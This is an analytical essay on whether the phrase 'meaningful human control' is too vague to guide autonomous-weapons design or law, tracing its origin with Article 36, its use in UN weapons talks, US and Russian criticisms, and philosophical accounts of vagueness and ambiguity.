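# Is "meaningful human control" too vague to guide weapons design or law?

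## Where the phrase came from and the law it entered

Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep substantial, not merely nominal, control over weapons or attacks. The British non-profit organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 for a debate about autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Campaigners, scholars and many governments adopted the phrase. Critics, including the United States and Russia, object that it does not make clear how much control is enough.

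### Weapons that pick their own targets

States have never agreed on an official definition of an autonomous weapon system. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) broadly describes such systems in its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. By that description, they are not new. Most existing weapons with autonomous functions are defensive, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which counts mines among them.

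Sensor-fused artillery shells, such as the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, are a more instructive case. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats by the organisation Article 36, uses them as a worked example. Shortly before launch, a commander chooses the area the shell will search. The shell's sensors look there for anything that fits a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell homes in on the first match and detonates. The commander controls the search area and the moment of launch but not which object the shell strikes, and the warm engine of a tractor or school bus could also fit the profile. Because the area is small and the search short, a commander can be expected to know what else might be in the way.

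By the usual definition the shell is an autonomous weapon. Yet in the same memorandum the organisation wrote that nobody had used fully autonomous weapons, and it treated the shell as a guide to how people control weapons now. The machines that campaigners fear would search a wider area for longer, perhaps with a looser target profile. These are largely differences of degree, which makes it hard to draw a clear line between those machines and the shell.

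### The law of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, places three main duties on people who plan or decide on attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at lawful targets. An object qualifies only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so a lorry that carries ammunition one day may be immune the next. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians by verifying the target, choosing suitable weapons and methods, and calling off the attack if necessary.

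The law sets no numerical threshold for proportionality. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that introduced the phrase, says in a footnote that nobody can explain where the balance of proportionality tips. A person has to make a moral judgement, and legal scholars and state institutions disagree even about what to weigh on each side. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that other terms in this law, such as "unnecessary suffering", also lack a definition. The phrase therefore entered a body of law that already relied on open-ended words.

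All three duties apply to an "attack", which in this law means an act of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or in defence. An attack can be larger than a single shot. In a background paper that Article 36 prepared for diplomats in April 2016, Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, wrote that an attack may strike several objects but needs some boundary in space, time or concept if the law is to function. If commanders could treat a whole offensive as one attack and judge it by its broad results, it might be judged lawful even though it contained many strikes that would have been unlawful on their own.

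Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "attack" in this way, with one decision at the start covering everything a machine struck over a wide area and a long time. He held that the duties bind people, not machines, and that a machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement. But he did not think existing law was enough to ensure this, because the Protocol sets no maximum size for an attack, and a state that wanted more freedom could read the word more broadly.

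Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the organisation is named, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review takes place well before any attack, and reviewers do not rule on particular attacks. They ask, for example, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific lawful target and whether it causes superfluous injury.

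Reviewing a rifle is separate from choosing its targets, since reviewers need not know whom a soldier will shoot. With a sensor-fused shell, part of that choice is built into the software, so reviewers have to know what the target profile will match, including things it shouldn't. In its 2013 memorandum, Article 36 asked how states could review such a weapon without that knowledge. In the paper that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", it also complained that Britain does not publish its reviews. It argued there that if British reviewers regard human involvement as necessary, they need to define it before they can approve or reject a weapon.

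Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) later explored whether states could use stronger weapons reviews to put a rule on human control into effect. Moyes had been more doubtful the year before. Reviewers test a weapon against duties that apply to attacks, so if the weapon leads to a looser definition of an attack, the review becomes less strict.

### A phrase for opening an argument

The phrase "human control" was in use before 2013. Experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control used it in a statement in Berlin in 2010. The US Department of Defense used it in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, one of two documents whose release set off the public debate, as Anderson and Waxman recount in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017). The organisation Article 36 expanded the phrase to "meaningful human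 control over individual attacks".

British policy prompted the phrase. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had left room for weapons that fire without it. According to the note, it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The note held that the second drone would be entirely legal if its controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly, but conceded that proportionality and distinction would be especially hard for a machine.

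Article 36 released its reply on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). It pointed out that a promise of human control excludes very little by itself, because somebody always sets some parameters of a machine's mission. Article 36 said that control had to be meaningful and had to cover each attack.

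Under that heading it listed three requirements, adding that there might be more:

- Information: the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
- Action: a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
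- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The organisation did not say how much information is adequate. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but thought control would no longer be meaningful once a system carried out multiple attacks that each called for timely consideration of target, context and effects.

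The organisation wanted all this in law. Ministers had already told Parliament that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, but the organisation answered that the existing rules neither expressly prohibited such weapons nor expressly required meaningful human control over every attack.

In its November 2013 memorandum, Article 36 moved from demanding meaningful human control to asking states what counts as such control over individual attacks. It described two cases that plainly fall short. One is a machine that roams at will and kills without reporting back, and the other is a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. It left governments to decide the cases in between.

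Moyes based his 2016 account on much the same two premises, that some human control is necessary and that it must be in some way substantial. The word "meaningful" expresses that threshold without saying where it lies, and mainly signals that a definition is still to come. He called the phrase "a space for discussion and negotiation" and wrote that Article 36 had always presented it as a way to structure a debate, not as the debate's conclusion. He then outlined the elements of control he thought states should discuss.

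That "always" is a slight overstatement. In April 2013 Article 36 had called for a binding obligation with a robust definition. In an updated paper for diplomats in May 2014, Article 36 (2014) again asked states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement. The two aims are compatible, since states can agree on a rule in outline and negotiate its content afterwards. But a phrase that is good for starting a negotiation may be poor as the resulting rule, and some of the disagreement over vagueness comes from people judging the phrase for different purposes.

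Heather Roff, a researcher who began working with Moyes on the concept in 2014, gives a blunter account in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in the United States. She reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate over a legally binding prohibition. She thinks this explains why the organisation offered so little detail on how the phrase would fit into international law or military doctrine. This is one colleague's recollection of private talk, written years later, and the debate had plainly exasperated her. But she was close to the work, and her report differs from Moyes's published account mainly in naming a ban as the goal. A political purpose does not show that the phrase is empty, since treaty terms generally come out of bargaining.

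### Geneva and the consensus rule

States have negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was adopted in 1980 and has 128 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, *Chapter XXVI*. The Convention is a general framework with five protocols, each of which restricts or prohibits certain weapons. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the parties can add more. A protocol on autonomous weapons would fit that structure easily.

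Getting one adopted is harder. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but the Convention's parties decide by consensus. A single objecting state can block a decision or even a mandate to hold talks, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. Because any party can veto the text, wording that each government can read in its own way is attractive.

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in 2016 decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. That group has led the talks since 2017. Its task at first was to explore and agree on possible recommendations, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It has since moved on to drafting elements for an international instrument. In November 2026 the parties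 pledged to develop new rules within two years, but Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reports that they left open whether the rules would be binding.

The phrase caught on at the first of the informal meetings, in May 2014. Many states welcomed it as a useful basis for discussion, while others wanted further development and study, according to UNIDIR. The institute noticed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some spoke of meaningful human control over weapon systems, and others of control over "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 Human Rights Watch (2016) was using the phrase to mean control over critical functions and saw emerging agreement that it should be a central point of the talks. Artificial intelligence researchers had by then used it in an open letter. The International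 Committee of the Red Cross still had it in the headline of a statement on 18 November 2026, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't say what must be controlled. Engineers who program and test the sensor-fused shell well could claim to control the weapon. The commander who places the search area and chooses when to fire could claim to control the attack. Nobody controls the selection of the particular vehicle, except by having set the conditions for it. Whether the shell is under meaningful human control therefore depends first on which of these the speaker means, and then on how much control is enough.

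"Meaningful human control" may be too vague to guide weapons design but not law, or the reverse. It can guide design if it helps an engineer decide how large an area a successor to the shell may search, for how long, and what its sensors may treat as a target. It can guide law if it helps a lawyer decide whether to approve the finished weapon, a commander's legal adviser decide whether to clear its use, and a diplomat draft a clause that other states will read and apply.

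## What the critics say is wrong with the phrase

Governments and scholars have called "meaningful human control" unclear ever since diplomats took it up, but they do not all have the same fault in mind. Their speeches and papers contain five separate complaints:

- No threshold. The word "meaningful" does not settle how much control is enough.
- Several meanings. Different speakers use the phrase for different requirements.
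- Wrong variable. Control is not what matters, so a rule about control would regulate the wrong thing.
- No single level. The right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation, so one standard cannot fit every case.
- No basis in law. The phrase is not a legal category.

A good definition would resolve the complaints that the phrase sets no threshold and has several meanings, but not the others, because a clear rule can still regulate the wrong thing, suit only some weapons or lack legal standing. The United States and Russia, the best-known critics, both put less weight on the missing threshold than on the other complaints.

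### "Too vague": the meeting of April 2015

France called meaningful human control "too vague" at the second informal meeting of experts, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). The report lists 32 states that spoke in the opening debate and 18 that showed interest in the concept. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who wrote the report, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

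The next day, French delegates repeated the complaint, said that "autonomy" seemed a more specific term and suggested that predictability was worth exploring. Indian delegates, who had been sceptical the year before, said their doubts had "deepened" because they could not see what the term meant, what it was for or what would follow from using it. Pakistani delegates said they were "equally confused". Chinese delegates warned against counting silent states as supporters.

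The most useful criticism came from Switzerland, whose delegates said that words such as "meaningful", "effective", "adequate" and "appropriate" have "no meaning by themselves" and advised discussing control in relation to a clearly identified goal. Control is adequate or inadequate for some purpose, so naming that purpose would give states something to measure control against. Switzerland was also among the 18 interested states, so its criticism was a request for more work on the idea.

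The complaint about the phrase was not always a pretext for avoiding regulation. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. France said it had no plans for such weapons and relied entirely on people to decide whether to fire.

Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the meeting, wrote in his report on the week that several states thought the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear" (quoted in Crootof's 2016 law journal article, *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*). He also recorded the view that it might serve as a policy approach but should not become a legal criterion, because its ambiguity could undermine existing targeting law. This objection is more serious than calling the phrase useless, because it implies that the phrase could damage rules that now work.

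Supporters of the phrase strengthened the critics' case somewhat by disagreeing about what it meant. Wareham conceded that delegates did not all understand the concept in the same way. For her campaign, she wrote, a requirement of meaningful human control simply mirrored the call for a comprehensive ban, stated as a duty instead of a prohibition. Poland welcomed the concept as a framework for discussion that left the final result open, so its support for the concept was not support for a ban.

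By the annual meeting of the Convention's parties in November 2015, the Americans had adopted the campaign's reading of the phrase and objected to it. They called the concept "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), a report by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. Israel called it "vague". These objections conflict. If the phrase amounts to a ban, it draws a fairly definite line, and the American complaint was about where that line fell.

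The organisation Article 36 answered both. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons*, its record of the April talks, it noted that no delegation had defended weapons without human control, or with control "devoid of meaning", and it invited states that found the term too vague to work on it. In November it added that the United States and Israel also promised that people would always control their weapons, and argued that to be credible they should explain how they ensured this and what level of control they required. This is a fair reply to a government that promises control but declines to describe it, though it does not establish how much control is enough.

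### The American case against "control"

Michael Meier gave the American opening statement when the experts met again a year later. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) said that many delegations and experts had found the term subjective and therefore difficult to understand, and that the United States shared the concern. He did not explain what made it subjective, but presumably he meant that two people could agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree over whether the control was meaningful. The same is true of proportionality, which is still a legal rule. Meier also objected that talk of control tends to focus attention on the moment of engagement, although people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use. He preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

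The United States then made its full case in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva expert group. The paper addresses clarity in one sentence, which complains that "human control" is open to "divergent interpretations that can hinder meaningful discussion". It spends far more space arguing that control is the wrong thing to regulate, because what matters is that force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators. The paper accepts that control can help with that, but argues that it is not an end in itself and that existing humanitarian treaties do not seek to increase it for its own sake.

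They offered two examples to separate control from judgement. In the first, an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends, and so has control but exercises little or no judgement. The second is a US Air Force safety system that takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

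The button example is weak. In 2013 Article 36 had used almost the same example to show someone without meaningful control. Both sides condemn the arrangement and differ only over whether to call it control. The American drafters mostly use the word for manual operation of a weapon, while Article 36 meant control over an attack, which includes knowing what the target is. But the drafters use the wider sense themselves elsewhere in the paper, where they argue that "smart" weapons have increased states' control over the use of force. One of their examples is the SMArt 155 shell, because people set its limits in advance. This is better evidence that "control" has several meanings than that control is the wrong variable.

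The collision system is the better example because it shows that taking control away from a person can serve that person's purposes. A campaigner could answer that pulling an aircraft out of a dive is very different from choosing whom to kill. But anyone who wants more human control still has to answer the Swiss question of what it is for.

The drafters also argued that no single level of human involvement suits every case. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems can strike incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be appropriate for them. Weapons are also controlled in such different ways that lessons from one may be of little use for another. Because the technology changes quickly, any new standards states wrote might soon be obsolete. The drafters recommended that governments share their practices and review each weapon throughout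 its development, guided by the principles of the law of war.

These points count against a rule that demands the same amount of control everywhere, such as human approval of every shot, but much less against one that demands enough control for the case at hand. The obsolescence argument likewise works best against a standard tied to a particular technology. A limit on how long a certain type of sensor may search could soon look arbitrary, but a requirement that the commander know what else is in the search area would probably stay relevant for longer.

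The United States is also badly placed to criticize "meaningful" for setting no threshold. Its drafters praised "appropriate" for the same flexibility, on the grounds that no fixed level of judgement fits every context.

In 2024 the United States repeated much of this case to the UN Secretary-General. It added that it does not use terms like "meaningful human control" in its own policies, because a focus on control would obscure the genuine challenges. But the same submission quoted with approval the expert group's statement, in its 2023 report, that control is needed to uphold compliance with humanitarian law, and added that software and autonomous functions can provide this control. The United States had therefore accepted a need for some kind of control, and the remaining dispute was over what counts as control.

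Crootof had anticipated this disagreement by imagining three states. The first requires a person to approve each of the weapon's actions, the second requires a person who can watch and veto them, and the third considers the original programming enough control. All three could sign a treaty that required meaningful human control. She cites a report that an American delegate had implied something like the third position in Geneva in 2014.

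### Russia's objection

Russia was friendlier to the phrase at first. In April 2015 its delegates said the human factor should grow as weapons became more autonomous, though they still had questions about the word "meaningful" and promised to do "serious homework". That November, according to Reaching Critical Will, Russia welcomed the April meeting for reaffirming the importance of meaningful human control.

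By 2021 Russia's position had hardened. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia accepted that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, however advanced. But it wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods", and it held that direct operation is not the only effective kind of control. It called the concept of meaningful human control "generally not relevant to the law" and said it would only risk politicising the talks, but it did not complain that the phrase lacks a threshold. By politicising, it probably meant sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to some states' preferences, which it opposes in the same paper.

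Legal critics are largely right that the phrase has no settled place in the law of war. But Article 36 proposed it as new law, and a proposal is not defective because it is new. Their objection is stronger against anyone who claims that the law already requires meaningful human control. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, which is a separate claim.

Russia has since shown that it can describe control in some detail. In 2024 the Russian Federation gave the UN Secretary-General a list of eight means of exercising it:

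- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of target
- limits on how long, how widely and on what scale the system operates
- timely intervention and deactivation
- tests in a real operating environment
- admitting only properly trained people to operate the system
- control over production
- control over disposal

The list sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum duration, and does not specify whether a state must use all eight means or may choose one. A government could claim that quality control at the factory counts as human control.

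In 2025 the Russian Federation kept the list and also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which closely matches the wording of the expert group's draft, and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Yet increased reliability is the first item on Russia's list. Russia evidently objects to other states making reliability an international standard, not to reliable weapons themselves.

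In a 2026 paper, Russia does not mention "meaningful human control", though it retains nearly the same means of control. It criticizes standards for the "responsible application" of military AI as subjective and says they leave open who judges a state's conduct and by what criteria. This criticism, though aimed at a different phrase, is the closest Russia comes to objecting to a missing threshold.

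In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (April 2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, found no sign that Russia's position was softening and compared that position with its conduct in Ukraine. Russian forces there fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming, so the operator can steer the drone or call off the strike until impact. Mako reports that they have used these drones to hunt civilians. This is the best evidence available for the American point that control is not an end in itself, since the operators had full control. It does not refute campaigners, who regard human control as necessary for lawful attacks but need not think it sufficient.

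### Structure, operation and control in name only

Masoud Zamani, who lectures on international law at the University of British Columbia, criticizes the phrase's lack of clarity more strongly than either government does. In *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), he argues that the phrase has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard. He finds the same problem in the 2013 paper that introduced the phrase, where Article 36 used it first for a commitment that Britain should make and spell out, and then for the line between forbidden and permitted weapons.

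Zamani then examines the clearest recent attempt to say what the phrase means, a list that the UN Secretary-General drew from states' submissions in 2024. On that list, people must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings and be able to exercise the judgement that humanitarian law requires. They must also be able to limit the system's tasks and targets, restrict the time, area and scale of its use, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. The limits on targets, the limits on time, area and scale, and the power to deactivate overlap with Russia's eight means. The main things missing from Russia's list are information about the particular attack and a person's judgement of it.

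Zamani finds the list unsatisfactory. He asks whether "the extent required by international humanitarian law" covers only existing rules or also future ones. He also objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features and takes too little account of differences between weapons. Some munitions cannot be recalled or interrupted once activated, although it is fairly easy to hold the person who launched them responsible. At the other extreme, a system might do the planning that human staff now do, and Zamani cannot tell whether the phrase would forbid it or only require an off switch.

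He concludes that meaningful human control works better as a "structural framework" than as an "operational standard". As a framework, it would ensure that people write the rules for these weapons, review each design and build in safeguards before anyone deploys the weapons. It would not guide a commander's decisions in battle. He draws a comparison with the tests international lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's conduct. Those tests suit that question, but a court that applied them to decide whether an individual had aided a crime would be using them for a different purpose.

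The distinction is helpful, but it moves the phrase away from what Article 36 asked for, which was control over *individual attacks*. In its structural role, the phrase would mostly govern what happens before any attack begins. Zamani also ends by calling for a concept that is "operationally viable", which is hard to reconcile with his view that the phrase does poorly as an operational standard.

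The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, or GCSP (2024), warned the expert group that a rule that left control undefined would restrict very little, because states would build in oversight that was "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" only in name. Critics such as the United States have the opposite worry, that a rule on control would restrict useful weapons. The centre cited research on automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's suggestions, which it said grows as the system becomes more autonomous. A person could therefore be assigned to oversee every strike and check none of them, while the state claimed to comply with the law. The centre wanted states to specify a person with enough understanding of the situation, and enough mental and physical capacity, to question what the system proposes.

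### The charge as an argument

Most of these critics stop short of the conclusion that the phrase can guide nobody. To reach it, someone would have to argue as follows:

1. The word "meaningful" sets no threshold.
2. Nobody can test whether a weapon or an attack meets a requirement that has no threshold.
3. A requirement that nobody can test cannot guide weapons design or law.
4. Specifying the requirement further cannot repair this.

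The argument depends heavily on premise 4. Without it, the argument shows only that states have not finished defining the phrase, which Article 36 would readily admit. None of the critics above asserts all four premises.

Premise 1 is close to common ground. France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Zamani and the GCSP all accept it or something close to it, and so does Richard Moyes of Article 36. The United States and Russia could accept it too, but their arguments depend little on it.

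Hardly anyone states premise 2 outright. Zamani comes close when he denies that the phrase is an enforceable standard. India made a similar point in 2015 about another term, arguing that without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, reviewers could not tell when a modified system needed a new legal review. According to Wareham, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an invited expert at the same meeting, disagreed and thought it should be possible to examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allows for meaningful human control. The premise is too strong in its general form, because a reviewer does not need an exact threshold to reject a weapon that shows its operator only a light and a button. But the phrase does not settle intermediate cases, which include the sensor-fused shell and its likely successors.

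On the legal side, the view closest to premise 3 is one Biontino recorded in 2015, that an ambiguous criterion would undermine targeting law. Crootof rejects it, pointing out that the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and on superfluous injury settle the extreme cases while leaving room for honest disagreement in between. On the design side, she cites the researchers Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who think the standard needs significantly more precision before designers can apply it. The United States cannot consistently hold premise 3 about design, because it instructs its own designers to allow for "appropriate" judgement. It supplements that instruction with more specific requirements, such as that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

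That practice also makes it hard for the United States to defend premise 4, although its arguments about variety and obsolescence are the critics' closest support for it. Those arguments imply that any single specification would fit some weapons badly and soon be out of date, which is a reason to specify by type of weapon and revise often. Russia's list likewise shows that a government can specify forms of control when it wants to, and Russia's dispute is over who gets to specify them.

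Crootof gives the best support for premise 4, though she disagrees with the conclusion. She observes that when scholars replace the phrase with a list of factors, states will argue over "sufficient information" or "proper training" instead, so the imprecision remains in the new terms. She still thinks arguing over the factors is more productive than arguing over the phrase. Zamani and the GCSP reject premise 4 altogether. Both ask states to specify what the phrase requires, which would be pointless if specification could not help.

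## Vague, ambiguous or contested: three different faults

Whether further specification can fix "meaningful human control" depends on what is wrong with it, and "too vague" describes the problem poorly. American courts strike down laws as "void for vagueness" when people cannot tell what the laws forbid. In *Vagueness in law and language*, the legal philosopher Waldron (1994) found that this label covers several different problems with meaning. The complaint in Geneva also covers more than one. The phrase is ambiguous because speakers use it in several senses, vague because each sense has borderline cases, and contested because people who understand one another may still disagree about what it properly requires.

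### Four definitions

A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct senses. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Endicott (1997) gives the example of "painter", which can mean an artist or a rope for mooring a boat. A listener can usually clear up an ambiguity by finding out which sense the speaker intended.

A term is vague if it has one sense but has borderline cases, where people know the facts and what the word means but do not know whether to apply it. You can measure a man's height to the millimetre and remain unsure whether to call him tall. Asking the speaker may not help, because the speaker may be just as unsure.

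A word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Tall" means little without a comparison group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that specifying one removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness. Some men are still borderline cases of "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman".

A general term covers many different things, but it can still be clear which ones. "Vehicle heavier than two tonnes" covers tanks, buses and lorries, and a weighbridge settles nearly every case. The philosopher Roy Sorensen strictly separates generality from vagueness, and Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, agrees that most arguments for the value of vagueness in law confuse the two, though he thinks vagueness does have a function there. Some people bring the same confusion into this debate when they favour "meaningful human control" because it can cover weapons that nobody has invented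 yet. A duty on "anyone who orders an attack, with any weapon" would also cover those weapons, and it would be much more precise about who must act.

The philosopher Gallie (1956) introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. People who use such a concept argue endlessly over its proper use. Their dispute is genuine and their arguments are respectable, but no argument can settle it.

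We can tell the three faults apart by what happens after speakers explain what they mean by a term. If the term is ambiguous, they discover that they were talking about different things. If it is vague, they agree on its meaning but are unsure about the same borderline cases. If it is essentially contested, each understands the other's use and still maintains that it is wrong.

### Control of what, and by whom

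The word "human" causes the least trouble because it is general, covering designers, commanders and operators alike. "Control" causes more because the phrase does not specify who controls what. Any of the three may control the weapon system, its critical functions or the individual attack, which makes nine possible readings.

The readings can be divided further. Crootof lists five aspects of an attack that people might control to different degrees: why they target something, how they use force, who or what the attack harms, when it happens and where. She distinguishes between the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack and the person who carries it out. Kakko's *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022) also finds it unclear where in the chain of command human control should apply.

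"Meaningful human control" is ambiguous because speakers use it for different requirements. If everyone took it to mean that some person must control some part of the process, it would leave details unspecified, but it would be general rather than ambiguous, and almost any weapon would satisfy it.

Suppose Crootof's three imaginary states, X, Y and Z, have to judge a drone that patrols a stretch of road for an hour and attacks any vehicle that matches the profile of an armoured car. State X, which wants a person "in the loop", forbids the drone unless someone approves each strike. State Y, which wants a person "on the loop", allows it as long as an operator watches and can veto a strike. State Z, which accepts programming alone as enough control and leaves people "off the loop", lets it patrol unwatched. The three states know the same facts about the drone, and no further facts would settle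 their disagreement. According to Crootof, campaigners for a ban favour State X's reading because it would permit little beyond semi-autonomous weapons.

Heather Roff thinks the image of a loop has muddled the debate. In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that human control always meant processes and rules, not physical control over a weapon. She and Moyes placed these processes and rules before, during and after a war. Her account is good evidence of what the two of them intended when they helped develop the phrase. But asking speakers what they mean, the usual way to resolve ambiguity, does not work well now that dozens of governments use the phrase for their own purposes.

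Even "meaningful" has two senses. It can mean substantial, which is a matter of degree, or it can describe the kind of involvement a person has. Crootof quotes a 2016 paper in which the organisation Article 36 used the second sense, preferring the word partly because "it implies human meaning" and not something bureaucratic. An operator who steers a missile precisely through a window without considering who is inside has a great deal of control in the first sense and arguably very little in the second.

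### From ten minutes to one second

If states agreed on State X's reading, which requires an operator to approve each target, the rule would no longer be ambiguous, but it would still be vague.

A weapon system might show its operator a proposed target, with a video of it, a map of the surroundings and the reasons for the proposal, for the operator to approve or reject. With ten minutes for each target, a trained operator can compare the video with other intelligence, look for civilians nearby and ask a colleague. With two minutes, there may be no time to ask a colleague. With twenty seconds, the operator can probably check that the object looks like a tank, but perhaps not what is parked behind it. With one second, the operator can do little more than press a button.

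Now shorten the review one second at a time:

1. An operator with 600 seconds to review a target has meaningful control.
2. If an operator with some number of seconds has meaningful control, then so does an operator with one second less.
3. Therefore an operator with one second has meaningful control.

Both premises look true, but applying the second 599 times leads to an absurd conclusion. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the original version, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap. The paradox has troubled philosophers since the fourth century BC (Schiffer 2015, *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*). Endicott calls the second premise the tolerance principle and treats its apparent truth as the mark of a vague term. The principle must fail somewhere, but nobody can identify the exact second at which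 it does.

No one can say at which second the doubtful cases begin, either. An operator with 600 seconds is a clear case, and one second less would hardly make a clear case doubtful, so the line between clear and doubtful cases is itself vague. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Endicott rejects this view, but the disagreement makes no practical difference to the operator, who can't use a boundary that nobody can know.

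Ethics has similar cases. *Vague Value*, an article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, gives the example of someone who must choose between saving a friend and saving strangers. Saving the friend seems permissible if a few strangers die as a result, and wrong if very many do, but no exact number marks the change.

If states set a required review time in seconds, they would address only one of the things that matter. Twenty seconds may be plenty to review a strike on a warship alone on the open sea but far too little for one on a lorry in a market street. Control also depends on how large an area the weapon searches, for how long, and what it will accept as a target.

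These factors have no common unit. Compare two weapons that both hunt tanks. The first gives its operator sixty seconds to review each target and searches four square kilometres for half an hour. The second gives thirty seconds but searches only one square kilometre for ten minutes. It is hard to say which is under more control. Adding five seconds to the first weapon's review time doesn't clearly put it ahead, as it would if the two were equal. Endicott takes this test from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who uses it to show that two options do not lie on a single scale. Endicott's own example is a rope, which ought to be both strong and light. A formula could combine strength and weight into one score, but someone would have to choose how much each should count.

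Target type is even harder to measure because it has no unit. A profile that matches only a certain warship's radar is narrower than one that matches any warm engine, but nobody can say by how much. Endicott coined the word "immensurate" for such features. A treaty could limit each factor separately, but the threshold for meaningful control can't be defined by a single number.

Some comparisons remain easy even without a threshold, so the term still gives designers some guidance. A weapon that gives its operator more time, searches a smaller area for a shorter period and attacks fewer kinds of target is under more human control than one that does worse on every count. An engineer who halves the search area and changes nothing else also increases control.

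### Why borderline cases do not make a term empty

Crootof describes a clear case of meaningful human control and a clear case of its absence. In the first, a well-trained and informed person monitors the weapon and approves everything it does. In the second, an untrained and uninformed person responds to a red light, like the button-presser in Article 36's 2013 memorandum. Crootof calls this person a "human rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat. The wide grey area in between includes defence against cyberattacks, which happen so fast that waiting for someone to approve each response would be dangerous.

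Kakko regards a similar arrangement, in which a person can only answer "yes" or "no" to a system's suggestions, as human control but not meaningful human control. If he is right, the word "meaningful" excludes an arrangement that "human control" alone would include.

Many laws use terms of this kind. Endicott discusses a British law of 1994 that lets the police shut down night-time gatherings where loud music is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. He imagines an organiser who turns the volume down imperceptibly after each conviction. If no single step matters, the courts will eventually convict him for playing "Greensleeves" on a Walkman. In practice some court will acquit him, at a somewhat arbitrary point. The law still has meaning, because it clearly covers music that distresses half a county and clearly doesn't cover the Walkman. As Endicott notes, a borderline case can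 exist only between cases where the term clearly applies and ones where it clearly doesn't.

A rule that required meaningful control would oblige a commander to consider what the control is for and whether it achieves that. This holds even if, as a critic might argue, "meaningful" is emptier than "serious distress" because it merely tells people to set their own standard. Endicott calls such terms "dummy standards". In his example, a person asks a friend to buy "enough" bananas without saying how many. The friend still has to consider how many people will eat them, so the request differs from "as many as you like".

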